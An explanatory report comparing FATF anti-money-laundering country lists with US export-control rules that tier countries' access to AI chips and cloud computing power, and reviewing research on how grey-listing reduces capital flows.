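# What anti-money-laundering country lists teach about tiered access to AI computing power

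## What are anti-money-laundering country lists and tiered access to computing power?

Anti-money-laundering country lists are public lists of countries that an official body has judged too weak in their defences against illicit money. The best known come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF keeps a "grey list" of countries that have serious gaps and have agreed to close them, and a much shorter "black list" of countries it regards as high-risk. Tiered access to computing power is a newer idea. A government sorts countries into tiers by how much it trusts them, and a country's tier determines how easily buyers there can get the specialised chips that companies use to train advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States has tried this twice, in a January 2025 rule that it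 never enforced and in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

### The Financial Action Task Force

Money laundering is making the proceeds of crime look as if they came from a lawful source. A trafficker cannot easily buy a block of flats with cash, but the purchase attracts less suspicion if the money first passes through a few restaurants, a shell company and two foreign bank accounts. Launderers favour places where banks and company registrars ask the fewest questions, so one country's lax controls become a problem for the rest. FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* begins its case for listing countries with the point that global safeguards are "only as strong as the jurisdiction with the weakest measures".

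The G-7 group of large economies formed FATF in 1989, according to *FATF Publications* by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that deals with financial crime. Governments first gave FATF a temporary mandate, which they kept renewing until April 2019, when ministers agreed to one with no end date (FATF 2019). A legal commentary, *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020*, stresses that FATF has no treaty or other binding founding instrument and that its acts "are mere recommendations".

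FATF's standards become legally binding only when a parliament or regulator writes them into national rules. But almost every country takes part. FATF (2025) reports that 40 member jurisdictions sit in the Plenary, its decision-making meeting, and that nine regional bodies apply the same standards to their own members. Russia's membership remains suspended, as FATF (2026) confirmed after its June meeting.

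### Getting on the grey list, and off it

The path to a listing usually begins with a mutual evaluation, a periodic peer review of a country's system. Under the procedures that FATF (2022) published, and amended in June 2026, assessors grade whether the country's laws meet the 40 Recommendations, which FATF calls technical compliance. They also grade how well those laws work in practice, against 11 "Immediate Outcomes".

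Bad enough grades put a country into review. On the thresholds that FATF gives, any one of these is sufficient:

- 20 or more Recommendations on which the country is non-compliant or only partially compliant;
- the same poor grades on three or more of six core Recommendations, among them those on customer checks, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions;
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low;
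- low effectiveness on six or more outcomes.

A country can also enter review without a bad report if it stays outside its regional body, delays publishing its evaluation, or is nominated by another government because of a specific risk.

FATF does not actively review every country that qualifies. It used to put those with larger financial sectors first, with USD 5 billion in assets as a guide. In October 2024 it changed its priorities for the next round of evaluations (FATF 2024). It now gives priority to qualifying countries that are FATF members, that the World Bank classes as high-income (unless they have two banks or fewer), or that have financial sectors holding more than USD 10 billion. It actively reviews the United Nations' least developed countries only if it agrees that they pose a significant risk, and it may then give them two years to prepare instead of one. FATF expected the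 change to halve the number of low-capacity countries that it lists in the coming round. So a country's absence from the list is weak evidence that its controls are sound, since one with poor controls may be left off because its banks are too small to matter much abroad.

After the evaluation comes an observation period, normally a year, in which the country can fix the problems the assessors found. If it makes too little progress, one of four regional review teams (FATF calls them Joint Groups) drafts an action plan in consultation with its government. The government then makes a "high-level political commitment" to carry out the plan by set dates, and FATF adds the country to the grey list. Every grey-listed country has therefore agreed, at least formally, to cooperate.

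The plans call for results as well as legislation. Kenya's plan, as FATF (2026) summarised it in June, includes more investigations and prosecutions for money laundering, a regulator for trusts, and accurate records of beneficial owners. Beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control a company or trust, even if the papers name someone else. Listed countries report progress up to three times a year. After a country finishes its plan, experts visit to confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last, and the Plenary decides by consensus whether to remove the country from the list.

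Monaco went through these steps fairly quickly. FATF listed it in June 2024, with a plan that covered requests to other countries to seize criminal assets, penalties for firms that broke the rules, and staff for its courts and financial intelligence unit. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and called for a visit. It removed Monaco on 30 October 2026, a little over two years after listing it (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*). Others take far longer. The Democratic Republic of the Congo left the same day after four years on the list. Haiti has been listed since June 2021, and all the deadlines in its plan have passed.

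A country that misses its deadline can be moved to the black list, but the move is not automatic. Myanmar committed to its plan in February 2020, and the plan expired in September 2021. FATF moved Myanmar to the black list in October 2022, when most of the plan was still undone.

### What each list asks of other countries

FATF revises both lists at its plenaries in February, June and October. After the June 2026 meeting, 22 countries were on the grey list and three were on the black list. In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list and left the black list unchanged. The summary of that meeting in *International cooperation* (2026), by Finland's financial supervisor FIN-FSA, lists no additions, which leaves 18 countries on the grey list.

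| List | Countries after October 2026 | What FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Restrict or cut financial ties |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Apply enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take FATF's findings into account in their own risk analysis |

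Enhanced due diligence means checking customers and monitoring their activity more closely. Countermeasures are much stricter. For North Korea, FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) lists three: close the branches and subsidiaries of North Korean banks, limit business with North Korean persons, and end correspondent banking, in which one bank makes and receives payments abroad through accounts at another. For Iran, the measures include a ban on new correspondent relationships and a review of existing ones, but FATF still wants countries to handle humanitarian aid, food and medical supplies, and family remittances case by case, according to risk.

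By contrast, FATF "does not call for the application of enhanced due diligence measures" to grey-listed countries. It adds that its standards do not envisage de-risking, which means dropping a whole class of customers or countries instead of judging each one. It asks only that governments and firms consider its findings. Yet FATF openly wants the list to put some pressure on countries, and says that public warnings push them to reform "in order to maintain their position in the global economy". Since FATF doesn't order anyone to act against grey-listed countries, that pressure comes from banks, investors and other governments that react to the news.

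National law can make the request binding or leave it optional. In the United States, the FinCEN notice reprinted in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) says only that financial institutions should consider FATF's stance when they review their policies. Britain has recently narrowed its rule. According to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), since 30 June 2026 firms have had to apply enhanced checks because of a customer's country alone only if that country is on the black list. They must still apply the checks wherever they find a high risk for other reasons.

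The European Union is stricter. It keeps its own list of high-risk non-EU countries, which takes account of FATF's, and banks, lawyers and accountants must apply extra checks to transactions involving those countries. On 7 December 2026 the European Commission added Iraq, Kuwait and Papua New Guinea, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria* (2026). FATF had grey-listed all three earlier that year. Grey-listing does not formally call for extra checks, but within months it had led to compulsory ones across the EU. The same update removed Monaco, more than five weeks after FATF did.

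### Computing power and how developers get it

In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Training a model means passing very large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six of these operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

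Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly the scale of the largest model that Meta released in 2024, takes 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can in theory perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and might sustain 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, one chip would need nearly 3,000 years to train the model, and 16,000 chips would need about nine weeks. Frontier training, the training of the most capable models, has grown since then. The chips have to exchange results constantly during training, so developers want them close together in large data centres, with very fast connections.

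Few firms can supply such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, with competition from AMD, Google and some others, and nearly all the leading designers rely on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all the high-speed memory that sits beside the processor. A new factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and a new entrant would also need the know-how that existing manufacturers have built up over time. This concentration makes it easier for a government to control who gets the chips, because it has only a handful of companies to regulate.

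American export rules need a way to tell a powerful chip from an ordinary one, and for this they use total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the number of bits corrects for that. At 16 bits the H100 is half as fast, and 989 × 16 again gives about 15,800. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data, but the export rules do not count it.) Regulators can add TPP across chips, so a data centre with 1,000 H100s has a TPP of about 15.8 million. The measure is crude because it leaves out memory and the speed of the connections between chips, both of which matter a good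 deal in a large training run.

A developer can get this capacity by buying chips or renting access to them. Purchased chips, usually built into servers, must be put in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling. They are physical goods with a seller, a shipper and a destination, so a government can require an export licence for the sale. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own data centres and sell access to them over the internet, often by the hour. A customer on another continent can use the chips without any hardware crossing a border. The provider knows the name on the account, how the customer pays, and how many chips are running and for how long. It does not routinely look at what the customer is computing, and the named account holder may be a company acting for someone else.

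### Why compare the two

Banks have faced that last difficulty for decades. In both systems, a public authority sorts countries by risk, and private firms do most of the checking of individual customers. FATF grades governments, and each bank decides whether to open an account for, say, a trading company in Nairobi. A chip seller or cloud provider is in much the same position when an unfamiliar company asks for several thousand H100s. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim drew explicitly on banking when they proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules that would require cloud providers to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for.

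The two systems are only partly alike, since the grey list bans nothing and an export rule is law. But the chip rules are new, while research on FATF's lists and on bank checks goes back many years and covers four issues that bear directly on the chip rules. The first is side effects. A firm that fears penalties may find it cheaper to avoid a whole country than to examine each customer there. The second is compliance gaming, in which a government or firm meets the letter of a test without changing its underlying conduct. The third is diversion, in which someone passes a controlled good or service to a person or firm that isn't allowed to have it, often through a front company in a country with a better rating. The fourth is whether customer checks, which cost banks a great deal, find the people they are meant to find.

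## How does the United States rank countries for access to AI chips?

The United States ranks countries through export licences. A company generally needs no permission to ship advanced AI chips to Germany, but shipping them to China requires a licence, which officials have usually refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, decides how to treat each country. Its rules also cover "reexports" from one foreign country to another and "transfers" within a country. The rules apply to most advanced chips from foreign factories too, because those factories depend on American technology. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and later to Thailand may therefore need American permission for each shipment.

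In October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to export advanced chips to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to three groups of countries. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that concern the US government for broader national security reasons or because of missile technology, and at the time they included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company itself was in London. They could ship to most other buyers without a licence.

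### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but eased the requirement for some countries more than others. The controls covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 (an H100 has about 15,800), plus some weaker chips with high performance for their area.

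BIS argued that every country posed some risk of diversion, even an ally with good export controls. Chinese companies had already bought chips through subsidiaries in countries that the existing rules did not cover. BIS also reasoned that limiting the number of chips in a country would limit the models anyone could train there, because frontier training takes so many chips.

Commentators soon described the result as three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies from these places could generally buy chips without a licence if they signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. A firm located in a top-tier country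 did not qualify if its parent company was elsewhere.

The bottom tier consisted of the D:5 countries and Macau, where BIS kept its existing "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse by default. The middle tier included every other country, among them Poland, Switzerland, India, Brazil and Singapore.

BIS gave two tests for the top tier. The government had to have "implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies", and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. An assessor could check whether a country meets the first test by looking at its laws and enforcement record. The second is closer to a judgement about political alignment. Under these tests, BIS put ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top tier and the other 17 in the middle one, even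 though goods move between all 27 without customs checks.

The rule's limits on middle-tier countries are easier to grasp as numbers of chips. Dividing the cap for a whole country by the TPP of one H100 gives:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

| Limit on middle-tier countries | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Country cap, total to the end of 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
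| Country cap after government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | up to 100,000 |
| Approved company, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
| Approved company, per country, late 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | about 270,000 |
| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

Small orders needed no licence. The exporter had to ship directly to the final owner rather than through a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that its purchases from all suppliers that year did not exceed the limit. The exception was generous for a university or a hospital group, but it depended heavily on buyers reporting their purchases honestly.

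Larger orders needed a licence and counted against the country's cap of 50,000 H100s, which the whole country had to share for three years. That many chips would make about three clusters, each able to train a 400-billion-parameter model in nine weeks. BIS could double the cap if the country's government promised to protect the chips in ways that satisfied the US government.

A company could also get round the cap by becoming a "validated end user", which required a long application and security conditions at its data centres. BIS offered a national version to companies from anywhere outside the bottom tier. Each approved company got its own allowance in each country, separate from the country's cap, and several could operate in the same country. By 2027 a single approved company could have held more than six times as many chips as the cap allowed for everyone else in the country. The cap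 was therefore mainly an incentive to seek approval, and BIS wrote that it would "encourage such entities to meet the conditions". BIS set the allowances to keep approved companies about a year behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need.

The universal version was for companies from the top tier, such as the big American cloud providers. One authorisation let them build data centres anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau. They could put no more than 25% of their computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

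### Objections and non-enforcement

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Nvidia criticized the rule the day it was released, warning that it would weaken America's position. The European Commission objected to limits on some member states and not others, and said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February that governments in the middle tier would turn to China for computing power if they could not rely on American companies for it.

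Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the requirements would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS promised a replacement without settling its contents. The old rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some parts had restated earlier guidance.

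The caps never restricted anyone, so nobody knows how the three tiers would have worked. The only real evidence from the episode is about the politics of ranking countries. Governments that the United States regarded as friends resented being placed in the middle tier enough to lobby against it.

### Piecemeal changes in 2026

BIS then eased its policy on China, the main target of the controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The best known of these chips is Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory.

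The Federal Register sets out the conditions of the licences. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must show that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from American ones. The buyer in China must run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to prevent barred organisations from using the chips remotely.

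The volume limit leaves room for large exports. If a manufacturer shipped a million chips of one type to American customers, BIS could license up to 500,000 for China, ten times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. BIS can still refuse any application, so actual sales may fall below the limit. But a country in the lowest group could now receive more chips than the earlier rule would have allowed Portugal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises the H200 policy for creating ambiguity and enforcement problems, and for giving Chinese developers powerful chips they would not otherwise have had.

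In March 2026 news organisations reported on a draft rule that would have set requirements by the size of an installation. The administration withdrew it the same month. Tiers based on size avoid insulting governments with a low ranking, and they suit the concern about frontier training better than a list of countries does. But they also give a buyer a reason to split one large order among several companies, which an exporter can detect only by finding out who owns those companies.

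On 31 May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that exporters need a licence to supply any company whose parent is based in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself is. This requirement had applied since November 2023, so the law had not changed. The reminder suggests that some exporters had checked only the delivery address, or had assumed that the requirement lapsed with the Diffusion Rule. BIS did not ask companies to return chips they already had. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing their existing chips "until further notice".

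### Why renting was not exporting

All these measures covered chip sales. For years, a Chinese company could legally avoid them by renting computing power in another country. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In BIS's view, an export took place when hardware or code left the country, or when someone abroad could download the code. A customer in Shanghai who logged in to a data centre in Malaysia received only the results of a calculation, not a chip or a program.

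The distinction made sense when the main worry was that a foreign power might get hold of a machine and keep it. It matters much less for training an AI model, because the customer wants the finished model, which is a file, and doesn't need most of the chips once training is over. By 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology was describing cloud access as the "path of least resistance" for organisations that could not buy chips. Congress was considering a bill to make clear that export law covers such remote access.

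BIS had already warned in May 2025 that exporters might need a licence to supply a data centre that trains models for companies from China or other embargoed countries, according to *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, a note by another law firm, Hughes Hubbard. BIS added that it might put foreign firms on the Entity List, its blacklist of companies and organisations, for training models that could support weapons programmes or military intelligence, even if the firms had broken no export rule. Because the warning depended on what a model might be used for, it gave data centres no numerical threshold to plan around.

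### The November 2026 rule: data centres

BIS released its replacement for the Diffusion Rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. The agency's press notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is an odd origin for an export rule, although the Treasury has long experience of country lists, since it leads the American delegation to FATF. (The rule uses "super intelligence" throughout where earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order changed the official term. It covers the same kinds of chips.)

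*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule, places a condition on exporting the chips rather than redefining renting as exporting. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the exporter has "knowledge" that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by declining to ask. BIS also expects data centres to find out who owns and controls their customers.

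Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant amount as a total TPP of more than 12,000,000. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

This threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. At the rate assumed earlier for a real training run, 760 H100s would need nearly four years to train the 400-billion-parameter model. They could do other things, such as adapting an existing model or running one for many users, and BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. As chips improve, fewer will be needed to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200, a later design with a TPP of about 36,000, reaches it with only about 330 chips.

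BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work between them as a single system, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several of them. Suppose a company has linked sites in Malaysia and Indonesia, and each provides 400 H100s to a Chinese customer. Each site has a TPP of 6.3 million, but the total is 12.6 million, so the rule applies. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. It also says companies should comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power.

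The condition still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre buys them for local customers and later starts renting large amounts to a Chinese company, that change of use counts as a transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid this requirement, because BIS does not apply its usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

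Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion can fairly say it broke no rule when it signed its contracts. BIS can answer that it controls future shipments, so a data centre wanting new chips will have to comply whatever a court says about the old ones.

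BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese shopping or video company can therefore rent many thousands of chips for recommendations. The same chips can train a language model, so someone has to check that the company isn't using them for that.

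### The November 2026 rule: countries

The other main part of the rule is a new country list. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale to BIS. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, writes that these reports are monthly and identify the equipment, its processing power and everyone involved in the deal.

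The rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the Diffusion Rule had folded into its worldwide requirement. It formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the tiers and caps. BIS kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips that the Diffusion Rule introduced. It also made it harder for chip designers in countries under a licence requirement to convince a foreign factory that their designs fall outside the controls, so that they can't avoid the sales rules by having their own chips made abroad.

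The Secretary of Commerce can quickly add any country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also said that it will watch for governments that "tolerate evasion". It is considering consequences that include restrictions on imports into the United States, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower standing in the export control system generally. A government can therefore face penalties, including on trade unrelated to chips, for what private companies do on its territory.

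BIS explains its choice of the five countries only by describing them in the rule's summary as countries "which present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and referring in the background section to "an unacceptable risk of diversion". A risk can be above normal and still be acceptable, and BIS gives no measure of normal risk with either phrase. FATF's listing process at least begins with published grades and thresholds that a government can look up and dispute.

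The evidence for listing the Southeast Asian countries may be the press reports about Megaspeed that appeared days before the rule. Megaspeed, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore, allegedly passed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region, but denies wrongdoing. Brazil's listing is harder to explain. Queiroz points out that BIS names no Brazilian company and gives no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil, and concludes that the listing is a precaution. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for not explaining the listing, and suggests that the most likely reason is a large data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, in north-eastern Brazil, announced by TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese. If that is the reason, BIS listed Brazil because of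 who might use computing power there in future, rather than because chips had been diverted.

### The tiers that exist in practice

A buyer's access to AI chips now depends on where the chips are going and where the company behind the purchase is headquartered. BIS no longer publishes anything it calls a tier.

| Buyer | Licence to buy advanced chips? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers in most countries, including all 18 partners in the old top tier | No | The data-centre control still applies |
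| US-headquartered companies in the five named countries | No | The exporter must report the sale |
| Other companies in the five named countries | Yes | BIS can add more countries |
| Buyers in Groups D:1 and D:4 | Yes | Requirement restored in November 2026 |
| Buyers in Group D:5 and Macau | Yes | Case-by-case review for some chips since January 2026, with the 50% limit |
| Companies with a D:5 or Macau parent, in any country | Yes | Data centres also need a licence to rent them more than 12,000,000 TPP |

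Three companies building identical data centres in São Paulo would now face different licensing rules for importing AI chips. An American cloud provider's subsidiary could import them without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor would have to apply for one. A Chinese company's subsidiary would also have to apply, as it would have before November, and it would face the same requirement in Paris.

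Compared with the Diffusion Rule, middle-tier countries that BIS did not name and that lie outside the D groups gain the most. Poland and Portugal, for example, now have the same formal status as Germany and no cap. The five named countries were also in the middle tier, but they could buy without a licence while BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so the November change reduced their access. BIS has in effect stopped grading every country and gone back to naming the ones it distrusts, as FATF does with its lists.

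### Responses

Singapore responded to the listing by defending its reputation. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The government was also asking American officials for details and working with affected companies to assess the rule's possible impact. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect investment, including in data centres.

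Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, went furthest towards what Washington presumably wants. She said Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China and would "more closely scrutinize" companies, especially data centres. This is only a promise, but she made it within a day or so of the announcement, before the rule took effect.

Malaysia had acted before it was listed. On 13 November, three days before BIS put the rule on public display, its trade ministry, MITI, said that it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country again and, if so, whether legally. It had issued its own order on AI chips in 2025. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller* tells anyone who wants to export or tranship a chip to compare it with a technical list and to fill in an assessment form if it matches or if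 they aren't sure. These measures did not keep Malaysia off the list, and without published criteria its government cannot know whether BIS thought them too weak, thought them badly enforced, or gave them little weight.

In Brazil, Queiroz has focused on the exemption for American companies. Brazil uses a tax scheme called Redata to attract investment in data centres, but Brazilian firms that take it up may now have to wait for licences while American-owned competitors do not. The federal government also plans to spend about R$1 billion on supercomputing for AI, which could require thousands of advanced chips. Depending on which chips it picks, it may need Washington's permission for a public research machine. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep chips with owners that American authorities can easily punish, but it also gives American cloud providers an advantage in five growing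 markets.

Data-centre companies have been cautious so far. The day after the announcement, Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American operator Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was "still an interim rule". It is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the details afterwards. The deadline for existing data centres falls only four weeks after comments close, so many operators will have to apply for licences or drop customers before they know whether the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites will change.

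## How does a FATF listing cut money flows when it bans nothing?

A grey listing can reduce the money coming into a country because foreign banks treat it as a warning about their own legal risk. Most of them can legally carry on as before, but a bank risks a very large fine if it lets dirty money through and usually loses only the fees if it turns away an honest customer. The political scientist Julia Morse calls the resulting pressure "market enforcement", in which FATF publishes its judgement and private firms' reactions impose financial costs on the listed country.

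Researchers disagree about how much a FATF listing reduces the capital coming into a country. Their estimates range from no detectable fall to 7.6% of the country's GDP for the quarter.

### From a published list to a smaller credit line

Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that a public rating can move money when investors trust the body that issues it and the rated countries are competing for capital. She later explained the steps in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center.

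Regulators require banks to look harder at risky customers but leave the banks to work out who those customers are. Banks build scoring systems for this, and one of the main inputs is the country a customer comes from or sends money to. FATF's list is convenient here because it follows a known procedure and a computer model can treat a listing as a yes or no. Fines also give banks good reason to take the scores seriously. Morse put fines for money-laundering failures at close to $2 billion in 2021 alone, and cited Standard Chartered, a British bank that had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches.

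*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), describes what happens inside a bank when a country joins the list. Many banks keep a table of country risks in their compliance software and update it only when FATF publishes. Until then, most payments go through without anyone looking at them. After the update, the software may send a payment to a queue for an employee to check by hand, which makes it slower and much more expensive to process.

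Those costs can lead a bank to end a relationship. Suppose a New York bank earns $200,000 a year from handling dollar payments for a small bank in Nepal, and spends $120,000 of that on checks. If the listing raises the cost of checks to $220,000, the account loses money, even though the Nepalese bank has done nothing wrong. The New York bank can raise its fees, cut the credit it offers or close the account. A large bank in Vietnam, which is also on the list, might bring in enough business to cover the same increase. Morse therefore expects banks to leave places that are both risky and unprofitable.

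The list also affects reputations. It puts middle-income economies alongside Syria and Yemen, and investors who know little about a country may judge it by the others on the list. When Panama returned to the list, the rating agency Moody's warned that some international institutions might eventually cut back their dealings with Panamanian banks.

From there the costs spread to companies that need trade finance and families that receive money from abroad. Local banks complain to their government. Morse notes that, unusually for an industry, they lobby for stricter regulation of themselves, because that is the way off the list. In the Philippines, firms that handle remittances from overseas workers became important advocates of reform. Foreign bank lending to the country changed little when FATF first grey-listed it, but dropped sharply after FATF threatened a more serious listing. Lending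 to Turkey fell too, but FATF had also threatened to suspend Turkey's membership, so the listing may not explain the whole drop.

### Morse's evidence on laws and lending

Morse's most striking evidence is the spread of laws against terrorist financing. Fewer than 10 countries had such a law in 2001. The September 11 attacks prompted many more countries to pass one, but most of these laws had serious gaps, and by 2009 only about 20 countries had strong ones. FATF published the first of its current lists in February 2010. About six years later, more than 100 countries had strong laws. Morse concluded in her 2019 article that listing had significantly increased that number.

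To show that banks were behind the pressure, she examined cross-border bank liabilities, which she describes as lending from international banks to banks in the country. Her data covered 39 countries from 2010 to 2015, and FATF had listed ten of them. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, reports that these liabilities fell by approximately 16%. If a country's banks had borrowed $10 billion from banks abroad, that lending would shrink by about $1.6 billion.

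Sixteen percent is a big effect when banks are asked only to take note of the list. But the estimate is based on ten listed countries, a weakness later critics raised.

### Payments and capital

Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramaki studied payments instead of lending, using monthly records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Their results, summarised in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), show that between 2004 and 2014, joining the grey list reduced the number of payments a country received from the rest of the world by 7–10%. It had no consistent effect on payments out of the country or between two listed countries.

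That pattern fits Morse's account fairly well. If the listed economy had gone into recession, its residents would probably have sent fewer payments abroad as well. But the study measured the number of payments, not their value. If banks mostly dropped small transfers, the total value could have fallen by much less than 7%.

Kida and Paetzold, in a paper published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), measured the value of capital inflows. They used quarterly figures for 2000 to 2017 on foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other inflows such as loans and trade credit. The main difficulty was choosing what else to account for, because capital flows also depend on American interest rates, commodity prices, credit ratings and much else, any of which might change around the time of a listing. They generated 2,842 variables from 37 basic measures and combinations of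 them.

They then narrowed these down using double-selection lasso. Lasso is a statistical method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find what predicts capital flows and again to find what predicts a listing, and kept every variable that either run selected. With those held constant, capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 10.5%.

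Kida and Paetzold concede this seems large. During the global financial crisis, only a quarter of the developing and emerging economies in their data had a bigger quarterly fall. In a simpler comparison over time, they also found that inflows dropped sharply and then recovered within a few quarters. They suggest that investors who don't yet know how others will respond may be overreacting.

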